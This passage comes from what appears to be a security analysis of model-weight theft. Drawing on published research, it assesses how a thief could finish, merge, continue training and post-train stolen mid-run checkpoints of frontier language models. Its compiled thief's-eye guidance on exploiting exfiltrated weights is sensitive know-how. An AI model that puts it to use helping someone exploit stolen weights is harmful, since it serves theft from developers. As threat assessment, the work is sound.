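|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 12.7 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 10.4 | 59.8 → 63.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9% | 33.2 → 53.9 | 16.0 → 20.5 | 72.3 → 75.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2% | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 4% | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 20% | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 25% | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 67.3 → 69.3 |
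| K2-V2 70B | 22% | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |

Before mid-training began, every model had already reached more than 90 per cent of its later MMLU score. In mathematics, all except Apertus gained between about 21 and 36 points. These gains didn't depend only on the amount of extra training, since Apertus had the largest share of extra tokens but improved the least.

The differences are largest in hard reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the pre-trained model scored 0.0 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model scored 17.6 after the first of four mid-training stages and 46.9 after the last. On puzzles about which of eight people are lying, its score rose from 0.5 to 82.8.

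Some of this improvement comes from learning how to answer. The K2-V2 team asked its model to change one number on the left side of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the result would be 99. The pre-trained model repeated a wrong equation without stopping. After the first mid-training stage, it wrote 9y + 36 = 99 and correctly replaced the 4 with a 7. The pre-trained model could do more than this failure suggests. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ranged from 63 to 78 depending on the wording of the prompt. Mid-training data that include worked reasoning and instructions teach a model to set out its steps and finish its answer, as well as new facts and methods.

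The choice of data matters even when the starting checkpoint is the same. Marin ran the final phase of its 32-billion-parameter model twice with the same learning-rate schedule. The second run used better mathematics data, added educational Python code and shuffled the data more thoroughly. The score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, rose from 29.3 to 42.7, while the MMLU scores differed by only 1.8 points. A mid-run checkpoint therefore determines much of what the finished model will know, but later training can still change its technical skills considerably.

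### What a high learning rate hides

Mid-training usually combines better data with a falling learning rate, so a jump in scores can come from either. K2-V2 helps to separate the two because its learning rate had already fallen to 1 per cent of its peak before mid-training and stayed low and constant afterwards, so the improvement in reasoning must have come mainly from the data. Olmo 3's learning rate had also fallen to about a tenth of its peak when mid-training began.

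Lowering the learning rate itself improves a model, so a checkpoint saved while the rate is still high looks worse than it is. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training at a constant rate to crossing a canyon with steps that swing from side to side. The large steps carry the model along the canyon, but any single checkpoint is likely to land partway up a wall. Lowering the rate then brings the model down to the floor, which was already close.

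The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model with 16.3 billion parameters at a constant learning rate and started separate 100-billion-token decay runs after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. Each decay run produced a better model than the checkpoint it started from. The hidden quality is therefore present throughout the run, including in early checkpoints. A thief could release it by running a decay phase on substitute data, but would need suitable text and computing power.

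A developer can also raise the learning rate again after decaying it. Marin lowered the learning rate for its 8-billion-parameter model between 3.78 and 4.78 trillion tokens, raised it again when more time became available, continued to 11.1 trillion tokens and then ran a second decay phase. An archive from such a run would contain a checkpoint from the end of the first decay, less than halfway through training, that could be better than some later ones.

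### How merging works

Averaging checkpoints gives much the same benefit as the decay phase without further training. The procedure has few steps. Someone takes N checkpoints from the same run, saved at regular intervals while the learning rate was high. For each weight, a program adds up the N values and divides by N. It then writes the results into a new file of the same size and form as the originals:

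M_avg = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N

Suppose one weight has the values 0.52, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.49 in four checkpoints. Its merged value is their average, 0.50. If the best value is also about 0.50, the errors have cancelled. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, so a weight that is off by 0.04 adds about four times as much loss as one that is off by 0.02. If the errors of N checkpoints are independent, averaging divides the expected excess loss by N, but it helps very little if all the checkpoints are off in the same direction.

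Tian and colleagues showed why the result resembles a decay phase. Take four successive checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, and call the changes between them g₁, g₂ and g₃. The first change is present in three of the four checkpoints, the second in two and the third in one. The average is therefore:

θ₀ + ¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃

Averaging a run's checkpoints with equal weights gives approximately the model that training would have produced if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The match would be exact if the gradients stayed the same, but in a real decay phase each smaller step changes the point at which the next gradient is computed. Unequal weights can approximate other decay curves.

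### What the merging experiments found

The largest published experiments on merging checkpoints come from ByteDance. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 200 billion parameters, many of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Merging checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant raised the HumanEval score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6. Gains were smaller on some other tests, especially where the larger models already scored close to the maximum.

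To compare merging directly with decay, the ByteDance team split the 13-billion-parameter run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept a constant learning rate and the other decayed it, each for another 250 billion tokens. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch were clearly better than the decaying model early on, but later the two were about equal.

How well merging works depends on the number of checkpoints and the spacing between them. At the end of training, merging 15 checkpoints gave a result nearly one point better than merging three, and most experiments used ten. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter one. Early in training, merging widely spaced checkpoints gave worse results than using the latest checkpoint alone, because the weights were still changing too much. Merging also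 helped less once the learning rate was very low, since the checkpoints' weights were already similar.

Later work has proposed replacing the decay phase with checkpoint merging. Tian and colleagues started from a model that had seen 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. The branch with ordinary decay reached an average score of 62.7, while merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch reached 64.0. The merged model had a slightly higher loss (0.697 compared with 0.675), another sign that loss is an imperfect guide to ability. It kept an advantage of about one point after both models were trained on example answers. *Extra-Merge* (2026) adopted the equal-weight average as its baseline after finding that it gave a lower and steadier loss than averages that give recent checkpoints more weight.

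In another of Tian's experiments, merging two checkpoints gave more than half the improvement of merging eight. The latest checkpoint alone scored 55.1 in mathematics and 61.7 in code. Merging two checkpoints, 40 billion tokens apart, raised the scores to 56.6 and 63.6. Merging eight checkpoints covering the same 80 billion tokens raised them to 57.9 and 64.4.

Several checkpoints from one run can therefore be worth more to a thief than the newest one alone. Merging them needs no training data or optimizer state, and ordinary processors can do the arithmetic. The checkpoints a developer normally archives may even be suitably spaced for merging. If the company in the earlier inventory trained on 15 trillion tokens, its 240 checkpoints would be about 62 billion tokens apart, not far from the best interval ByteDance found for its 100-billion-parameter model. Ten weights-only checkpoints from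 the company in the inventory would take up 20 terabytes, and two would take up 4.

Merging has important limits. It adds a few points, whereas good mid-training data can add 20 or 30 in mathematics. Tian and colleagues found no further gain from merging checkpoints within a decay phase or from running a decay phase on a merged model, so a thief would not gain more by combining the two methods. When ByteDance continued pre-training from a merged model, the model had an early advantage that later disappeared. Merging is also unreliable for small models and parallel runs. Merging the two mid-training runs of the larger Olmo 3 raised its mathematics score to 69.7, from 66.8 for the better run, but Ettinger and colleagues saw no similar gain with the 7-billion-parameter model.

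### From base model to finished product

Even a base model that has completed mid-training falls well short of a finished product. The table below shows scores for each later stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, along with the base model's scores. The base model's scores on MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems, come from Ettinger and colleagues. Its scores on AIME and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, come from the K2-V2 team. The base model and its successors were not tested under identical conditions, so small differences in the first two columns mean little.

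| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| MATH | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | – | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
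| IFEval | 13.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety tests | – | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

A base model already has most of the finished model's knowledge, and it can complete code and answer exam questions, especially if the prompt contains a few examples to imitate. The first round of post-training accounts for most of the improvement in following instructions and in long chains of reasoning. A base model may also be unable to use long documents if its developers have not yet trained it to do so. On a test of finding and combining information in texts of 128,000 tokens, K2-V2 scored 12.0 after its second mid-training stage and 74.6 after its fourth.

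A checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning is much closer to the finished model. After 750 of 2,300 steps, Olmo 3 had already reached its final level in programming and on MATH. It was still nearly six points short on AIME, 20 points short on unfamiliar instructions and 15 points short on the safety tests. A thief who stole the model at the start of reinforcement learning would have gotten the version in the "preference pairs" column, which had a slightly lower AIME score.

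Later checkpoints can be worse at some tasks. The final K2-V2 base model scored 46.9 on AIME, down from 53.2 at the previous stage. Asked to explain quantum entanglement to three different audiences, it repeated itself and never answered, although the previous stage's model had handled the request well. Olmo 3's mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during training on long documents. A thief who could choose among checkpoints might therefore prefer an earlier one for some purposes.

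The Olmo figures probably understate how much reinforcement learning adds at the frontier. Before reinforcement learning began, Ettinger and colleagues had trained their model on reasoning written by two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it started with skills that other developers had already developed. A company with the strongest model in its field has no better model to learn from and has to produce more of that ability itself. Its early reinforcement-learning checkpoints could therefore be much further behind the finished model than Olmo's were.

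## Finishing pre-training without the original data and recipe

A thief who takes a mid-run checkpoint gets most of the model's general knowledge but little of the skill in mathematics and reasoning that comes later. To get the rest, the thief would have to train the model further, probably without the developer's optimizer state, learning-rate schedule, position in the data, data mix and some details of the architecture. Some of these are much easier to do without than others. Legitimate developers face the same gaps when they build on a model that someone else has released, so there is a fair amount of published evidence, mainly from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

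### Optimizer state

Losing the optimizer state does little harm, because the influence of old gradients on Adam's running averages soon fades. After k steps, the old value makes up a share β₂ᵏ of the average v. With DeepSeek's β₂ of 0.95, that share is 0.6 per cent after 100 steps, in a run of at least 350,000 steps. With 0.999, a common default, the share takes about 4,600 steps to fall below 1 per cent.

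The danger is in the first few steps. The formula for Adam given earlier left out the corrections that make the averages usable straight after a reset. On the first step, these set m to the gradient g and v to g². The update is then η × g/|g|, so a single batch moves every weight by the full learning rate. Normally, a weight whose gradients are mostly noise moves much less. If the sign of its gradient is random at each step and β₁ is 0.9, m is typically √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), or 0.23, times the size of a single gradient. A reset therefore makes the first step about four times too large for such weights, which can cause the spikes that *LLMTailor* warns about. The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero while the averages build up.

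In practice, models recover from losing their optimizer state. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues discarded it between datasets in all their experiments, because people who download an open model may not get it. In one experiment, they trained 405-million-parameter models on three successive portions of the same dataset, each with 100 billion tokens. The loss jumped at each reset, but models trained at a constant learning rate recovered immediately. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without Adam's averages as a common workflow. Deleting optimizer states from an archive would save a lot of space, but it would hardly hinder a thief who wanted to continue training.

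### The learning-rate schedule

The schedule matters more. For years, most developers of large models used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave after the warm-up. If p is the share of the decline completed, the rate is:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

Developers often set the minimum rate at a tenth of the maximum. The main alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, popularised it in 2024. That year, Hägele and colleagues found that a constant rate followed by a short decay could match a cosine schedule. The table compares the two schedules, omitting warm-up and assuming that warmup-stable-decay lowers the rate over the last fifth of the run.

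| Share of the run completed | Cosine: rate as a share of its peak | Warmup-stable-decay: rate as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 75% | 23% | 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A constant learning rate doesn't require the developer to fix the number of training tokens in advance, as a cosine schedule does. A thief with a checkpoint from the constant phase could therefore continue at the same rate for as long as data and budget allowed, then run a decay phase. Averaging several checkpoints can partly replace the decay. Late in a cosine run, the learning rate is already low. The thief could follow the schedule to its end, but new data would change the model only slowly. To teach the model much more, the thief would have to re-warm it by raising the learning rate and then lowering it again.

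Re-warming makes the model temporarily worse, even on familiar data. Ibrahim and colleagues took a model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, and raised its learning rate back to the original peak. The model's loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when they continued training on it, and by 0.35 when they switched to a different English dataset. With twice the peak rate, the increases were 0.2 and 0.45. Changing the data added 0.25 in both cases.

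In the previous section's canyon comparison, re-warming the learning rate moves the model back up the walls. Much of the resulting rise in loss is therefore the lost benefit of the earlier decay, which a second decay can restore. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models adapted best to new data when the learning rate was re-warmed and then lowered again.

A mid-run checkpoint taken before the learning-rate decay phase can be a better starting point for further training than the finished base model, even though it scores lower on tests. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) compared starting points that differed in how far the learning rate had fallen. Models whose rate was still high reached a lower final loss on the new data, with or without re-warming. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that open developers release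 an undecayed version for others to build on.

The exact settings matter less than the general shape of the schedule. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the learning rate to half, once or twice its original peak, the final losses differed only slightly. Warm-ups covering between 0 and 2 per cent of the new training gave similar results after 50 billion tokens. Batch size can also change partway through a run. The open project Marin tripled it while training an 8-billion-parameter model and multiplied the learning rate by about √3, from 0.0010 to 0.0017, and training remained fairly stable. A run can also move to a different kind of processor. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the larger Marin run moved from one generation of Google's AI processors to an older one after a slight adjustment.

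### The position in the data

The data loader's position lets a developer resume training without repeating or skipping text, so it matters only to someone who has the original data in the original order. With substitute data, the model will at worst see some documents again, since the original mix probably also includes the public web. Ibrahim and colleagues noticed no difference in preliminary tests when they shuffled old data instead of repeating it in the original order.

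The substitute data have to be well shuffled. In the 32-billion-parameter run, Marin ordered its N documents with a formula that took little compute, moving document number x to position (ax + b) mod N. If a is very small or very large, neighbouring documents stay close together, and stretches of training can consist of similar text. Near the end of the first attempt at a decay phase, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the loss on separate test text did not change. Marin used a more thorough shuffle for the second attempt, and the problem disappeared.

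### Forgetting and replay

Changing the data mix is a harder problem than losing any of these settings. A model trained on new data tends to get worse at what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, or mixing some of the old data into the new.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how well this works by pre-training models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continuing on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Each replayed token took the place of a new one, so the amount of training stayed the same. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch on the Pile and the new dataset combined.

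| Model and new data | Method | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, English | No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion, English | No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
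| | 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Mixing a little of the original data into the new training data prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected learning of the new data. In the German experiment, even 1 per cent original data in the mix cut the loss on the Pile from 3.56 to 2.83. Continuing to train the first model on the English data took half as many tokens as starting again from scratch.

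The 10-billion-parameter model with replay nearly matched the one trained from scratch on an average of 13 tests, scoring 47.7 against 48.0. But it scored 28.8 against 37.8 on the MMLU exam, where guessing would give about 25, which makes the result less reassuring for a thief with a frontier checkpoint. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that limited training data was the cause, and they point to a later project that used their methods and improved its MMLU score.

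The remaining gap of 0.02 in average loss is small for a 10-billion-parameter model, but at larger scales developers spend a lot of money on small improvements. Under the scaling law used earlier for Llama 3, a loss 0.02 higher would correspond to training the 405-billion-parameter model on only about a quarter of its data. Nobody knows whether the gap would be the same at that size. If it were, a thief who came this close to the developer's result would still have lost much of the benefit of a long training run.

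Replay also assumes access to the old data, which a thief may not have. A thief could use public data instead. Wang and colleagues continued training Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, whose training data Meta has not disclosed, and used a public web collection as a substitute for that data. Their formula predicted the loss curve almost perfectly. This suggests that public web text resembles Meta's data closely enough to track forgetting, but they did not test whether replaying it would prevent forgetting as well as replaying the original data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model could generate its own replay text, but leave this to future work. A thief might also learn something about the original data mix from the weights.

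A thief who wanted to finish a general-purpose model would mostly use web text, so the new data would resemble the old and the thief would need less replay. Without replay, the smaller model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 after training on other English text and by 1.39 after training on German.

### When substitute data can and can't help

Wang and colleagues' formula also shows when substitute data can improve a model on the kind of text it originally learned from:

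L = L₀ + A(S_old + S_new)^(−α) − C_old R_old − C_new R_new + B[1 − (1 + E·S_new)^(−β)]

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so it measures how much training has taken place. R measures how much the learning rate has decayed. The labels "old" and "new" mark the periods before and after the data changed, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The last term is the effect of changing the data. On the original kind of text, this term is a penalty that grows from zero towards B. Wang and colleagues found that the term did not depend on which checkpoint they started from.

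If we leave decay aside, the loss at the moment of the switch is L₀ + A·S_old^(−α). After unlimited training on the new data it would be L₀ + B. The loss on the original text can therefore fall below its starting value only if:

A·S_old^(−α) > B

The left side is how much the model can still improve with more training, and the right side is the harm from the mismatch in the data. Early in a run the left side is large, so even mediocre substitute data can improve the model. Near the end, more training on anything but data close to the original tends to make general performance worse. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the point at which this happens in a frontier model is unknown.

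Late checkpoints learn more slowly, even on the new data. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) draws on more than 450 training runs and finds that the longer the first stage of training lasted, the less each increase in second-stage data reduced the loss. A late checkpoint can still be more valuable to steal, because it starts from a lower loss. But a thief couldn't expect a few trillion more tokens to improve it as much as they would improve a fresh run.

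### What public data can replace

The open data mixes that developers have published give an idea of how much suitable data a thief could find. For the main part of its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin used a mix that was 97 per cent Nemotron-CC, a public collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text from the chip company Nvidia. Marin had trained on about 5.4 trillion tokens in total when it finished its first pass through Nemotron-CC, which implies that the collection holds roughly 5.2 trillion tokens. About 30 per cent of the mix was synthetic text, which is text written by language models. Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, supplies both general text and a mid-training mix.

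Whether that is enough depends on how much of the run is left. The last fifth of a 15.6-trillion-token run like Llama 3's would take about 3.1 trillion tokens, which Nemotron-CC alone could provide. A thief with a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through would need about 14 trillion and would have to combine datasets or repeat data.

Someone with good data still has to find the right proportions. Before Marin's first decay phase, the Marin team tested candidate sources in short runs that lowered the learning rate of a mostly trained model. A mix of 70 per cent ordinary web text and 30 per cent supposedly high-quality sources, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, improved the loss on similar text but not test scores. The team thinks these sources contain fewer passages that resemble test questions than the general web does. Scores improved when the team replaced half of the high-quality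 portion with FLAN, a public collection of worked tasks. But when FLAN made up the whole 30 per cent, the model did worse than with ordinary data alone.

A thief without the developer's recipe would have to work out independently which training data works well. One way of testing data requires a mostly trained model, which the thief already has, so the stolen checkpoint can be used to rebuild part of the missing recipe cheaply.

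Public data can also contain hidden faults. In its first attempt at the final phase of the 32-billion-parameter run, Marin accidentally included test questions from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, although such contamination normally inflates scores, because it had learned the problems in a different format from the one the standard test used. A newcomer may have to discover such problems itself, whereas a developer with an established data pipeline has already found many of them.

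Some data are difficult or impossible to replace. A developer may have licensed archives from publishers, which a rival could also license if the owners agreed. It may have synthetic data from its own unreleased models, which nobody else can generate without a model of similar quality. It may also have records of how people use its products, which can differ greatly from public data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a test built from its engineers' own coding sessions. The typical task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and its description was much shorter and vaguer. These are test tasks, not training data, but they suggest that someone who relied on public tasks would miss much of what happens in real work.

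The contribution of private data to a frontier model is hard to estimate because the companies that have such data do not publish the necessary comparisons. Marin's finished base model scored 74.7 on MMLU and 15.3 on the MATH test, while Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of the same size with an undisclosed data mix, scored 80.8 and 36.3. Private data may explain some of this gap, but a better choice of public data might close much of it, since Olmo 3 also did far better than Marin in mathematics after training on published data.

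### A change of data in the middle of a run

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model is a useful test of what happens when a developer runs out of the original data and continues with other data. For the first 3.78 trillion tokens, about 93 per cent of the mix came from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages, and the rest was code and mathematical text. As fresh DCLM data ran low, the team began the first of the run's two decay phases.

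The team then re-warmed the model by raising the learning rate tenfold, back to its earlier peak, over 2,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. During those steps it trained the model on a blend of the old and new collections, then switched to the new mix of Nemotron-CC and code. The team expected a substantial spike in loss, and the loss did jump, but it soon settled slightly below its level before the decay phase. Training continued on the new data for more than 6 trillion tokens. After a second decay phase, according to Marin, the model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of similar size.

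The old and new data were both general English web text, so the change was mild. The team also kept the optimizer state and knew its own settings. It trained the model on a small batch of overlapping data during the switch, a step that a thief without the old mix could only imitate. Even so, the case shows that the main source of data can change completely partway through pre-training without ruining the model.

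### Architecture details

The files show most of the architecture. The names and dimensions of the weight tables give the number of layers and their width, and a configuration file stored with them usually supplies the rest. Without that file, some details are ambiguous. In Marin's larger model, for example, the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, uses vectors of 5,120 numbers divided among 40 heads, but the same dimensions would fit 80 heads of half the size.

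Other settings do not affect the dimensions of the weights. These include the scale of the rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, and the number of experts that process each token in a mixture-of-experts model. A wrong value usually makes the model predict text badly, so the error would be obvious. The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens that the model processes, is in a separate file. The weights are of little use without it or a close reconstruction.

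A model can also adapt to some changes in its design. After 2.7 trillion tokens, the Marin team realised that it had given its smaller model the rotary settings of Llama 2 instead of Llama 3. It corrected them during the run, and the only apparent consequence was a brief spike in loss. In the larger model, it later added QK-Norm, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. The team started from the existing weights and re-warmed the learning rate over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first but recovered after about 10 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what the model had already seen.

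### How continued training fails

Marin added QK-Norm because the larger model's training run was failing. For about 70,000 steps, the loss had occasionally spiked and recovered. The team limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and skipped unusually large steps. None of this solved the problem, and at 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer state from an earlier checkpoint stabilized the run for a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimizer also helped only briefly. The spikes stopped entirely after the team added QK-Norm to the architecture.

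A thief could unknowingly take a checkpoint with the same kind of weakness. The weights may produce good text and still become unstable as training continues, and the thief may not have the logs or messages in which the developer recorded the problem and its solution. In this case, even the people who trained the model needed several attempts to find the cause.

Mixture-of-experts models can also fail because of their router, the component that chooses which experts process each token. When the data change, the router may send too many tokens to a few experts and leave others almost idle, which wastes capacity and slows training. Developers use balancing methods to prevent this, and a thief might have to find suitable settings by trial and error.

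Ibrahim and colleagues, however, describe a successful example. DeepSeek took an undecayed checkpoint of its mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 30 per cent of them replayed. The model became much better at code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. DeepSeek had the original data, so this shows that routing can survive a long second stage of training under good conditions.

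### When an earlier checkpoint is the better starting point

Long pre-training can make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pre-training. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction-following, and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the result.

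To find the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Further training also changes the weights, and the damage it does grows with the length of the earlier training. At some point this damage outweighs the benefit of starting from a better model.

It is unclear whether frontier models have this problem. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on fewer than 40. Springer and colleagues found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens (about 430 per parameter). If tokens per parameter is what matters, the largest models are far below the level at which the problem appears.

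Other research points to the learning rate instead, which would make the effect relevant to models of any size. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a good solution. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½λx², where x is the distance from the best value and λ is the sharpness. A plain gradient step changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The distance shrinks only if:

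λ < 2/η

At a high learning rate, the model can't stay in a very narrow valley of the loss landscape because each step throws it out. When the rate falls, the model can settle into a narrower valley. Later training with larger steps may then push it out, causing it to forget some of what it learned.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on public checkpoints. In two models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after instruction tuning also jumped when the decay began. They note that this correlation does not prove the cause. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without decay. The models without decay performed better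 after instruction tuning, even where they had looked worse before it.

The Marin team found the opposite. Their 8-billion-parameter model responded poorly to instruction tuning after the first decay phase. They then lowered the learning rate by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens, and the instruction-tuning results improved. At the end of the first decay, the rate was still close to the peak rate of a comparable Olmo model, so the two findings may apply to different ranges of learning rates. The settings used for instruction tuning also matter, since Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates at that stage caused less forgetting.

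These effects amount to a few points, far less than good mid-training can add in mathematics, so they would rarely make a very early checkpoint the best choice. But a thief with a whole archive of checkpoints might do better with the last one before the decay phase than with the finished base model, particularly if they planned to train on a lot of new data.

### An exact copy, an equal or something useful

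A thief's chances of success depend on the goal. Reproducing the developer's final model is practically impossible without the full training state, the remaining data in the right order, the training code and the plans for every later stage. Even Marin's own two attempts at a final phase, which started from the same checkpoint, produced clearly different models.

Reaching similar ability is more realistic, at least in general knowledge. A checkpoint from late in pre-training already has most of that knowledge, and the experiments with replay and Marin's change of data suggest that other web text can supply much of the rest. In mathematics, code and long reasoning, the result would depend on how well the thief's mid-training mix matched the developer's. Public mixes produce large gains in open models, but no published test compares them with a leading company's private mix on the same frontier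 checkpoint. The controlled experiments also stop at 10 billion parameters, while Llama 3's largest model is 40 times that size and DeepSeek-V4's is 160 times.

The evidence is strongest for the most modest goal, getting something useful, and includes a case at close to frontier scale. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued pre-training it on a large mix dominated by code. The loss on Cursor's own codebase fell throughout, by about the same amount with each doubling of training. In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor found that a lower loss after this stage led to better results in later reinforcement learning.

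Kimi K2.5 was already a finished model, and Cursor wanted to make it better at one kind of work. A mid-run checkpoint would need more training to become as useful, but it would probably learn at least as well from new data. A company with Cursor's skills and computing power could benefit from it without recreating the original recipe.

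## Adding post-training and building further on a stolen model

A thief who steals a finished base model, or finishes training a partial one, still has to post-train it. Several developers have published detailed recipes for this, and companies that lawfully build on others' open weights have shown how far an outsider can get without the original data. The hardest part to copy is large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, which can now take more computing power than training the base model did.

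### Public recipes for each step

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, is a three-step post-training recipe that the institute has since used for its Olmo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model was trained on, describes the version used for OLMo 2. The recipe begins with instruction tuning on example answers. The public collection for this step contains 939,344 prompts.

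Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers comes next. Older methods trained a separate reward model on the pairs, but direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the main model straight away. Write Δ for the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability since this step began. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(β(Δ_better − Δ_worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The constant β controls how strongly the pair affects the model. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

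The last step is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. For OLMo 2, these problems came from the training portions of two public math datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and from prompts with instructions that software can verify.

A thief could download nearly everything these steps require. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published a separate dataset for each step, including examples with long worked reasoning. NVIDIA released about 33 million examples alongside its own models, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). About two thirds are mathematics and most of the others are code. For a later family of models, NVIDIA promises in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release the post-training software, the recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute.

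A post-training recipe made for one model may need adjusting for another. The Allen Institute developed its Tülu 3 recipe on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 required significantly higher learning rates. A thief would have to find such settings by trial and error, but instruction-tuning runs are short, so each mistake would waste little time and compute.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

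DeepSeek gave the clearest demonstration of what reinforcement learning can add to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model answers each question several times, and a program scores the answers. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward r compared with the rest of its group:

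advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

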